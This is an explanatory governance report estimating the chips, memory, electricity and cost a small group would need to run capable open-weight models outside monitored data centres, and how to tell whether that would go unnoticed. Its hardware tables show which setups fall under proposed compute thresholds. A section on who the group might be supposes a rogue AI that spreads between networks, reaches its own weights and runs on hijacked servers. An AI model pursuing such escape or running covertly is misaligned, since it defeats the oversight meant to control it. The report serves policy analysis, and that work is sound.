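# Could a small group secretly run a harmful AI system? The hardware and electricity it would need

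## What it would mean to run an AI system outside monitored data centres

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it runs on. The most capable AI systems are developed in very large buildings full of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for this approach. Big AI projects need thousands of chips in one place, drawing tens of megawatts, so outsiders can find them. Chips are easy to count, their holders can stop others from using them, and only a handful of companies can make the advanced ones. Data, algorithms and finished models are harder to control because they can be copied for almost nothing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives much the same reasons for building international checks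 around computing hardware.

All this assumes that dangerous AI needs large data centres. The Asterisk magazine article *How We Can Regulate AI* argues that the most dangerous models are also the easiest to regulate, because creating them takes data centres the size of football fields. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, on the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors have a manageable number of places to watch if breaking an agreement takes a large data centre, but not if a few machines in a rented room are enough.

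Much therefore depends on whether a few people could run a harmful AI system on equipment cheap and low-powered enough to escape attention. Supporters of compute governance acknowledge the difficulty. Sastry and colleagues wrote that a single copy of a model needs relatively little hardware, and that finding the computers running such copies would be extremely hard. This is partly why they want to regulate development, before the copies exist. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thought that with serious effort inspectors could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, but expected some other kinds of AI activity to be harder to verify. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) goes further and argues that protections aimed at large systems leave "serious security holes" for small ones.

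### Making a model and running one

An AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says in its glossary that they represent the strength of the connections inside a neural network. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer runs a huge body of examples through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model on an input to get an answer. Language models process text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and write one token at a time.

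Engineers measure computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. The usual reference point for hardware is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. It performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one such chip.

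Training a large model takes vastly more computation than using it to write a single token. The European Union's AI Act, as Puri notes, puts a model in its "systemic risk" category at 10^25 FLOP of training. A single H100 running at its peak speed would need about 300 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days, and in practice longer, since chips rarely reach their peak. They would also have to exchange results constantly, which is why developers put them in one place with very fast connections. Inference takes one pass through the weights for each token. For a model with a hundred billion weights, that is around two hundred billion operations, which an H100 at peak speed could do in less than a thousandth of a second. Memory is usually the tighter limit. The chips have to hold the weights and read through them for every token, so the speed of a single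 copy often depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second.

Only the developer has to pay for training a model. Anyone who later has the file pays only for inference. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues put the hardware for one copy of a large model at "perhaps only a few dozen chips". Most of the world's AI chips are used for inference because they serve enormous numbers of customers at once. Amazon's cloud business, in a figure the same paper cites, put inference at 90 per cent of its machine-learning work. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) reports that developers trained and ran large models almost exclusively in data centres, but that describes industry practice, which a group with no customers would not need to follow.

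Several techniques further reduce the hardware needed to run a model. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits in less memory but loses some quality. Distillation trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but the machine must still keep all the weights available. Fine-tuning, a short burst of extra training, changes how an existing model behaves. It takes very little computing power compared with the original training, and Sastry and colleagues warn that it can make a model less safe.

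The file itself may be free if the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer lets anyone download the weights. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) records a recent example, GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026 under a permissive licence.

### Four questions that get run together

Asking whether a small group could run a harmful AI system usually means asking four questions. Can the group run one copy of a capable model? Can it run enough copies to do serious harm? Can it make or obtain such a model? Can it do all this without anyone noticing?

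Running one copy of a model mostly takes memory and a modest number of chips. A small group could clearly do this with a small model. Puri studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and points out that consumer devices can increasingly run them. But a model that fits on a laptop is weaker than the best model of its day, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown models of this size to be capable enough for the harmful campaigns in the study.

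How much output a group could produce is a separate question, because one copy of a system can only write so fast. Puri took past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, broke each into the text, images and audio that an AI system would have to produce, and measured the computation this took on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. Ten V100s, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, provided more computation than the upper estimate for every campaign. Fraud and propaganda require volume, but the individual messages don't have to be brilliant, so the result is weak evidence about a system that has to outwit well-equipped defenders for months. Damage also doesn't always grow with the number of copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that helps design a pathogen, where the design could spread widely even if the model ran only once.

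A small group cannot train a frontier model today, and the football-field argument is strongest on this point. But the group might download a model or steal one. Sastry and colleagues name hacking and insider espionage as ways that unreleased weights could escape. The group might also wait until training takes less computation. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes a sequence in which the largest investors reach a dangerous ability first and smaller actors reach it later, as the computation required falls. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, from the time of GPT-4, Heim and his host considered a future, perhaps a decade or two away, in which a home computer could train a model that then required a supercomputer. Heim was partly reassured that governments and large companies would by then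 have much better models to defend with. His reasoning implies that a given model becomes less dangerous as defenders' models improve, which may be true for computer security but is harder to believe for biological weapons.

Whether a group goes unnoticed depends on what others are looking for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, and judge that this is probably too little for electricity use to reveal a secret site. Besides the building and its power use, chip sellers or people who know about the project could expose it. A group may also stay hidden until it does something harmful, which is long enough for some purposes.

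An answer to one of these questions can be misleading when applied to another. Making the newest models takes a gigawatt of power, but that figure is almost no help in estimating what it takes to run a stolen one. Running a model on a gaming PC shows that one copy of something can run there, but not whether it is dangerous. The questions are also linked, because every extra copy needs more chips and electricity, so a group that wants to do more becomes easier to find.

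### Who the group might be, and what it could spend

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reproduces a scale of attackers that gives a rough idea of the resources each might have. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Next is a lone professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000. A criminal syndicate or a well-resourced terrorist organisation might field ten experienced people for several months with up to $1 million. The levels above that are states and their agencies, with $10 million for a standard operation and up to $1 billion for a top priority.

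These budgets are for breaking into an AI company, and a group that also had to buy and run hardware would need more money. They still give a rough idea of what each kind of group could afford. The lone professional could afford Puri's ten old chips. A criminal group could also use the proceeds of its crimes to pay for the machines. A terrorist cell of three or four people probably has much less than a million dollars.

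A rogue team inside a company doesn't fit the ladder well. The RAND report puts insiders on the same rung as the syndicates, although insiders have far less money, because their access is hard to buy. Such a team may already have the weights and a legitimate reason to use chips, but it would have difficulty hiding what the chips are doing from its colleagues.

The last candidate is an AI system acting without permission. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Sastry and colleagues imagine a future model that spreads from network to network like a computer worm. They add that the risk may be worse for models that a company uses only internally, since these could more easily reach private code and even their own weights. Such a system would depend on whatever computing it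 could take or persuade someone to provide, rather than on an ordinary budget.

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim was fairly optimistic that an AI system running secretly on hijacked servers would be noticed. He guessed that most data centres already run at 80 per cent of capacity or more, so the system would crowd out paying customers and somebody would complain. He compared it to malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, which victims noticed because their machines slowed down. The argument is good for hijacked servers, but it has much less force if a person willingly supplies the machines. The case is then again that of a small human group, with the AI as an unusually capable member.

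### A scale of sizes, from a brain to a campus

An AI system's hardware footprint is the chips, memory, space, cooling, electricity and money it needs. Electricity is the most convenient single measure because nearly all of it turns into heat that must be removed.

| Size | Power | H100-equivalents | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | No agreed figure | Less than many light bulbs use |
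| Gaming PC | Under 1 kilowatt | A fraction of one | A box under a desk, on an ordinary socket |
| Eight-chip server | About 10 kilowatts | 8 | One heavy unit in a rack |
| Container | 100 kilowatts | About 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary-looking cooling |
| Site | 10 megawatts | About 10,000 | A building of some 2,000 square metres with large cooling equipment |
| Campus | 1 gigawatt | Around a million | A group of very large buildings |

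The server figure comes from Sastry and colleagues, who give 10.2 kilowatts for Nvidia's eight-chip H100 machine. The container and site sizes come from Koopmanschap and Barten. For the campus, Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists two sites whose computing equipment alone draws more than a gigawatt. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent to that draw. The larger site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for computing and has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 100,000 at the leading data centres in mid-2024.

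At scales from a single server to a large data centre, each H100-equivalent draws about a kilowatt. The eight-chip machine draws nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and Colossus 2, which has newer hardware, draws about 0.85 per H100-equivalent. This figure will fall as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. A container that holds 100 H100-equivalents today will hold more in a few years on the same power supply.

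The examples so far are all in the lower part of the table. Puri's ten V100s draw about 3 kilowatts, more than a gaming PC and less than the server. The "few dozen chips" that Sastry and colleagues allow for one copy of a large model would draw perhaps 30 to 60 kilowatts if they are H100s, as much as several servers but less than a full container. Regulators' proposals would cover some of these smaller systems. A compute threshold is the amount of computation or hardware above which a rule applies, and the lowest hardware threshold among the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 16 H100s, or two of the eight-chip servers. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in gaming PCs, and leaves open whether those cards could be enough to break an agreement.

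## The memory, computing power and electricity one running model needs

To run a model, a gaming PC first needs enough memory to hold it. Speed, power draw and cost can then be calculated by hand by multiplying a few numbers. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the theory for companies that serve models to many customers at once. Its simplest case, one model on one chip, also describes a small group with one machine.

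### Fitting the weights into memory

The space that the weights take up is the number of parameters times the bits that each one uses, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes:

weights in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Many developers publish their models' weights at 16 bits each. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 GB, twice the memory of Nvidia's largest gaming card. It takes 32 GB at 8 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits.

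Quantization reduces each weight from 16 bits to 4. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, so the software splits the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale, and rounds every weight to one of sixteen steps on that scale. Storing the scales brings common 4-bit formats to about 4.5 bits per weight, so the file for the 32-billion-parameter model is about 18 GB rather than 16 GB.

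Rounding from 16 bits to 8 usually changes a model's test scores so little that the difference is hard to measure. At 4 bits the loss is normally visible but small, and below about 3 bits most models get much worse. Large models tend to tolerate rounding better than small ones. A model at 4 bits usually beats one half its size at 8 bits, which takes up the same amount of memory, so 4 bits has become the usual choice for people who run models at home. Short test questions may understate the damage, because a model working through a task of several hundred steps has several hundred chances to make a mistake caused by rounding. Developers can avoid much of the loss by training at low precision from the start. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a conference talk about running models on one's own hardware, gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained in its own 4-bit format,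 NVFP4.

Using fewer bits also reduces the number of chips needed. Erdil calculates that an efficient commercial service running Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, would use thirteen H100s at 16 bits, seven at 8 bits and four at 4 bits. The cost of a million tokens falls from 70 cents to 23 cents. Erdil considers quantization most useful when it brings a model just under a hardware limit, such as the memory of a single card or server. For a small group, fitting within that limit can mean buying one gaming PC instead of a rack of equipment.

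### Working memory grows with the text

The weights are not the only thing in memory. While a model writes, the machine keeps a record of every token so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. Engineers call this record the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" that it holds. Its size is a simple product:

cache in bytes = layers × key and value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens of text

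Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 64 layers, each with eight key heads and eight value heads of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, these keys and values take about 262 kilobytes of memory per token. A conversation therefore takes 2.6 GB at 10,000 tokens and 26 GB at 100,000, which is more than the model's weights take at 4 bits. On a 32 GB card, the weights use 18 GB and other software uses a little, which leaves room for roughly 50,000 tokens of text.

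Designers have worked hard to shrink this cache, since long texts matter to commercial customers too. Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, needs about 360 kilobytes per token by Erdil's figures. DeepSeek-V3 is more than five times as large but needs only about 60, because it stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Users can also compress the cache themselves. ice-ice-bear's *Pushing Qwen3.5-122B from 28.3 to 51 tok per second* (2026) describes running a 122-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer for AI work with 128 GB of memory. Compressing the cache raised its capacity from 355,000 tokens to 1.4 million, enough for five very long conversations instead of one, but cut the speed from 51 tokens per second to 39.

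Memory still limits a gaming card's ability to handle long documents. *Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, a guide for the widely used model-running program vLLM, gives a limit of 64,000 tokens for that model on a 32 GB card. That is plenty for an email or a short program, but tight for an agent that has to work with a large body of code at once.

### Why memory sets the speed

For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition with every weight it uses. That makes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 64 billion operations per token for an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. The chip also has to read the weights from memory again for every token, because its fast internal storage is far too small to hold them. This puts a ceiling on the speed of a single answer:

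tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. For each token, it must read all the weights of the model it is running, which takes about 19 milliseconds for a 32-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight (64 GB). The arithmetic for that token takes 0.064 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. Reading the weights therefore takes about 300 times as long as calculating with them, and the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time when it serves one user. Halving the bits per weight nearly doubles the maximum speed, but doubling the chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory makes it hardly any faster.

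Arithmetic speed matters more when the model is processing its input than when it is generating text. The whole document is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 6.4 × 10^14 operations to process a 10,000-token document, which takes an H100 at peak speed under a second and a gaming card several seconds. The model must also compare each token with all the earlier ones, and for very long documents these comparisons account for most of the arithmetic.

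Real machines write more slowly than their memory bandwidth would allow. A user's post on Nvidia's forum, *Custom built vLLM + Qwen3.5-35B on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, compares the theoretical and measured speeds of a model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The DGX Spark reads 273 GB per second, so at one byte per parameter it could write at most 91 tokens per second. The user measured about 49, or 54 per cent of the limit. With 500,000 tokens of text in memory, the speed fell to 25 tokens per second, partly because the machine had to read the cache as well as the weights.

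Speculative decoding can get past the ceiling. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, reading its weights only once. The software keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first rejected one, and a correction rule ensures that the result follows the same probabilities as the large model's own writing. By Erdil's formula, drafts of four tokens yield about three tokens per pass if each drafted token has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance. The gain in speed is smaller than this because drafting takes time, but speculative decoding roughly doubled the speed of the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama at a slightly higher cost per token.

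Home users also use drafting. In another forum thread, *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark*, people report 30 to 35 tokens per second from a 27-billion-parameter model with a drafting method called DFlash. Without drafting, the DGX Spark's bandwidth would allow only about 20, even at 4 bits. The Qwen3.5-122B post reports an 80 per cent speed gain on an unchanged machine from better software, including drafting. A bandwidth estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two in either direction, which is enough to distinguish a model that runs on a desktop machine from one that needs a data centre.

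### Large in memory, small in computation

Everything so far assumes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba introduced on 4 December. The model has about 35 billion main parameters and 256 experts. For each token it uses eight of those experts plus one shared expert, so about 3.8 billion parameters are active.

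The model's choice of experts changes from token to token, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory it can read quickly. The amount of memory needed depends on how many parameters the model stores, while the amount of arithmetic and reading from memory depends on how many it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters stored | Used per token | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits |
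|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3.8 billion | 17.5 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 62.5 GB | 3 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 20 GB |

The figures for Flash-Next come from Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, and those for the dense model and GLM-5.2 come from Osman. GLM-5.2 stores nearly 28 times as much as the dense 27-billion-parameter model, but reads only one and a half times as much for each token. A model's headline parameter count can also leave out some of its parameters. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, notes that the model has a further 20.5 billion parameters in a look-up table for short sequences of tokens. At 4 bits each, these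 would add about 10 GB. Because a look-up needs only a few rows at a time, the table can be stored in slower, cheaper memory.

Raschka (2026), in *Blog and Notes*, ran Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model on the same DGX Spark. The mixture-of-experts model generated text 4.8 times as fast. The formula predicts a larger gain, since that model uses about a seventh as many parameters per token, but routing and other fixed work also take time.

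This design lets a small group run models that once needed data-centre chips on computers with a lot of fairly slow memory, which are cheaper per gigabyte than graphics cards. On a DGX Spark, a dense model of 125 billion parameters would generate only four or five tokens per second, while a mixture-of-experts model of the same size could generate at most about 90.

### Why a busy server is so much cheaper

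A chip can't write the tenth word of an answer before the ninth, but it can write the next word of many different answers in the same pass. Since it reads the weights once for all of them, the idle arithmetic units finally have something to do. Engineers call this batching. Erdil gives the batch size at which reading and arithmetic take equally long:

best batch = bytes per weight × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

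For an H100 with 16-bit weights, this comes to about 300 requests. Up to that number, additional customers barely slow the others down if their texts are short. But each customer needs a separate cache, which the chip also has to read. With 100,000 tokens of text per customer, Mistral Large 2 needs 36 GB of cache for each, so with more than seven customers the chips spend more time reading caches than weights.

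Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching than dense ones, because different answers use different experts. oaoage reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B writes about 330 tokens per second for a single user on one H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. With 64 requests at once, each gets about 42 tokens per second, for a total of 2,660, or eight times the single-user figure. Erdil's theory explains this eightfold gain. A single token uses one in 32 of the experts, but 64 tokens with randomly chosen experts would together use about 87 per cent of them. The chip then reads roughly eight times as many weights per pass to produce 64 times as many tokens, which makes it about eight times as productive. The match between theory and test is partly luck, since the test also used speculative decoding, but the mechanism is clear enough.

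Getting more output from the same chip also reduces the electricity used per token. The energy for one token, in joules, is the machine's power in watts divided by its tokens per second. If the chip produces eight times as many tokens per second, each token takes slightly more than an eighth of the energy, because a busy chip draws more power than a half-idle one.

A group with several tasks to run in parallel can batch them on its own machine, without outside customers. Solmaz (2026), in a short post about a 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reported 50 tokens per second for each of four simultaneous requests, or 200 in total, on the chip that powers the DGX Spark. Each request ran about as fast as the single request the forum user had measured with an earlier version of the model. Hardware that can run one copy of a model at a reasonable speed can usually run several.

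### What the hardware costs in late 2026

Models have become easier to fit into small machines, but the machines have become much more expensive. The 32 GB gaming card, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999. In summer 2026, TechSpot put its average price at close to $5,000, 41 per cent higher than in February. Windows Central found the cheapest new one at the retailer Newegg for $4,799.99, and noted that a complete gaming PC containing the same card could cost less than the card alone. In early November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that prices for graphics cards in general had risen 35 per cent in three months.

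Much of the price increase comes from memory. Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026) attributes it to enormous orders from AI data centres, and adds that Nvidia is said to allocate scarce memory to whichever products earn the most per gigabyte. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, also names rising memory costs as a reason cards have stayed expensive. A small group needs memory above all, so it competes with the world's largest companies for the same parts. The increase is a problem for an amateur with $1,000 but makes little difference to a criminal syndicate with $1 million.

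Old hardware is still an option. Osman still uses RTX 3090 cards, released in 2020 with 24 GB each, and says they now sell for more than they did when new. Older data-centre chips can also run current models, but a buyer needs more of them. Erdil calculates that running Llama 3 70B as fast as each chip allows takes 24 H100s or 102 V100s, the 2017 chips that Puri used as a yardstick, and that the V100s are still about a third slower. Each new generation roughly halves the number of chips needed for the same cost per token. Second-hand equipment therefore saves money on the purchase, but the extra space and electricity it needs use up some of that saving.

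### A 32-billion-parameter model on a gaming PC

A dense model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits has a nominal 16 GB of weights, or 18 GB with the scales. It fits on one RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. The card reads about 1,790 GB per second, and dividing that by 16 GB gives a ceiling of 112 tokens per second. At the 54 per cent of the ceiling that the forum user achieved on the DGX Spark, the PC would write about 60 tokens, or around 45 words, per second, which is many times faster than anyone reads. Speculative decoding could raise the speed back towards the ceiling.

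The card's rated power is 575 watts. With the processor, fans and losses in the power supply, the whole PC draws perhaps 750 watts at full load, about as much as a small microwave oven. Running at full load all month, it would use about 550 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 900 for an average American household and a little over 200 for a typical British one. The PC would be obvious on a British electricity bill, but so would an electric car or a heat pump. At an American price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the PC would add about $93 a month to the bill.

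Writing continuously for a month, one answer at a time, the PC would produce almost 160 million tokens. Each token takes about 12 joules. With the $5,000 purchase spread over three years and electricity added, a million tokens cost roughly $1.50. Erdil's efficient service could sell a million tokens from a model twice the size for 23 cents. The sixfold difference comes mostly from batching. Someone who wanted only cheap text would not buy the PC, but its owner gets a model that no company can monitor, restrict or switch off.

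### A trillion-parameter model

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than any gaming card has. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company released the weights at the end of October. Raschka's notes list two others of similar size, Amazon's Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling with 975 billion. At 4 bits, a trillion parameters take 500 GB, or about 560 GB with the scales, not counting working memory. Sixteen RTX 5090s would together hold only 512 GB.

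A group could assemble that much memory in several ways. Osman says that GLM-5.2, which is about three-quarters the size, runs at 4 bits on a DGX Station, an Nvidia workstation that fits under a desk, or on a server with eight RTX PRO 6000s. Those are professional graphics cards with 96 GB each, so eight provide 768 GB. Six DGX Sparks linked by network cables would provide the same amount. Linking fewer of them is an established practice, and *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 on 2× NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10) with SGLang* (2026) documents a pair serving one model. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB, which leaves about 80 GB for text.

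The speeds below assume that the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5.2 does. At 4 bits per parameter, it reads about 20 GB for each token. In the simplest arrangement, each machine or card holds some of the layers and they take turns, so one user gets the bandwidth of only one of them at a time.

| | 32 billion parameters, gaming PC | 1 trillion, six DGX Sparks | 1 trillion, eight RTX PRO 6000s | 1 trillion, eight H100s |
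|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 768 GB | 768 GB | 640 GB |
| Price | About $5,000 | $24,000 at 2025 launch prices | Nearly $70,000 for the cards at 2025 launch prices | About $11,700 a month to rent |
| Power at full load | 0.75 kW | 1.4 kW | 6 kW | 10.2 kW |
| Tokens per second, one user | About 60 | 7 to 14 | 50 to 90 | 100 to 200 |
| Electricity in a month | 550 kWh | 1,050 kWh | 4,400 kWh | 7,400 kWh |
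| Average American households | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5 | 8 |

The launch prices predate most of the rise in memory costs, so a buyer today should expect to pay more. The power figures are somewhat high, because a machine that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory rarely reaches its rated draw. The rental cost assumes Erdil's rate of $2 per H100 per hour. Buying the server new would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

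Chips can also work on the same layer together. This combines their memory bandwidth, but they must exchange results about four times per layer, or 240 times per token for a model with 60 layers. Erdil estimates that each exchange takes at least 7 microseconds inside one server, and about 10 more for every doubling of the number of servers. In large installations these delays become the main limit, and doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about a fifth. This is why the H100 estimate stops at 200 tokens per second, although the combined bandwidth of the eight chips would allow over a thousand. Erdil calculates a similar top speed, 215 tokens per second on fourteen H100s, for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses about 37 billion per token. Desktop machines joined by ordinary network equipment have longer delays and would gain less from working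 together.

The linked desktops are the cheapest way to run a trillion-parameter model, and they use only slightly more electricity than an American home. They generate ten tokens per second, about the pace of fast reading. That would be tolerable for a person asking questions but very slow for an agent that generates tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. A task of 100,000 tokens would take nearly three hours, compared with about eleven minutes on the H100 server at 150 tokens per second.

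A single user on that server pays much more per token in exchange for speed. At 150 tokens per second, the rent of $16 an hour comes to about $30 per million tokens, while Erdil's efficient service for DeepSeek-V3, which spreads the model over 54 H100s and handles 247 requests at once, charges $1.10. The server's electricity, 7,400 kilowatt-hours a month, would cost less than $1,300, about a ninth of the rent. A group at this scale would run out of money long before it ran out of power, and its electricity use matters mainly because other people might notice it.

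The eight H100s are half of the 16 that the strictest of the proposed international agreements would allow without control, but the biggest models would exceed that limit. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in August. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-Max needs at least 1,200 GB. Two H100 servers hold 1,280 GB, which is too little once the scales and the working memory are included, so the model would need a third server, bringing the total to 24 H100s. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips has enough memory, about 2,300 GB, but its computing power equals that of about 18 H100s, which is also over the limit.

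## How fast the hardware needed for a given ability is shrinking

A group that can't afford the servers for today's largest models could wait until a smaller model does the same work. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

### One gaming card against the best models

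Epoch worked out the largest model that each card could hold at 4 bits, with room for about 8,000 tokens of text. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090. Epoch then picked the best open-weight models under the limit at each date and fitted a straight line to their scores over time. It fitted another line to the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines, in months.

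| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena Elo | A rating based on people's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

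The first three lags are close together partly because the index includes the other two tests. The LM Arena lag is much longer. In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, with 14 billion parameters, scored 33 per cent ten months later, but LM Arena voters still clearly preferred GPT-4's answers. No model that fits on one card overtook GPT-4 in the voting until Google's Gemma 2 27B did in June 2024. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, an unofficial figure that would make it nearly 70 times the size of Gemma.

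Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The GPT-4 example is consistent with this, though voters also reward style.

Qwen3-32B still fits on a 5090 if its answers are assumed to be longer. Epoch notes that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. By its figures, that would raise working memory from 6.6 to 15 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) and cut the 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters. But Qwen3-32B has a smaller cache, which needs only about 5 GB for that much text.

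### The lag in late 2026

More recent measurements mostly cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its earlier estimate was three months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

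Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure for long tasks, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimates that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months, so the gap would close if both rates held.

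The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (October 2026) put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, at least half a year behind closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The four-month average is therefore too short for cyber abilities, which are among those that matter most for harm.

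In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to compare models from many different years on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on an old test, other models can match their scores while remaining less capable overall. Cloutier and colleagues still think open models have made real progress recently. They say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

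Many of these leading open models are far too large for a gaming card. Ergo, for example, is about 27 times Epoch's limit. A single-card model is therefore probably more than four months behind. The growth of leading models tends to lengthen this lag. The largest gaming card still has 32 GB, as it did in early 2025, while the largest open-weight models have grown from DeepSeek's 671 billion parameters to Alibaba's 2.4 trillion. Faster improvement in single-card models tends to shorten the lag. Epoch found in 2025 that they were gaining 125 points a year in the LM Arena ratings, compared with 80 for the frontier. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is a lag of six months to a year and a half. A gaming PC would then match the leading models from some point between mid-2025 and mid-2026, at least on tests.

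### Ten times smaller in a year

Puri measured how the model size needed to reach a given score changed over time, whereas Epoch held the hardware fixed and measured time. Puri's data covered more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models above a given average score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for an average of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell significantly at the other four score levels, which ranged from 30 to 50 per cent.

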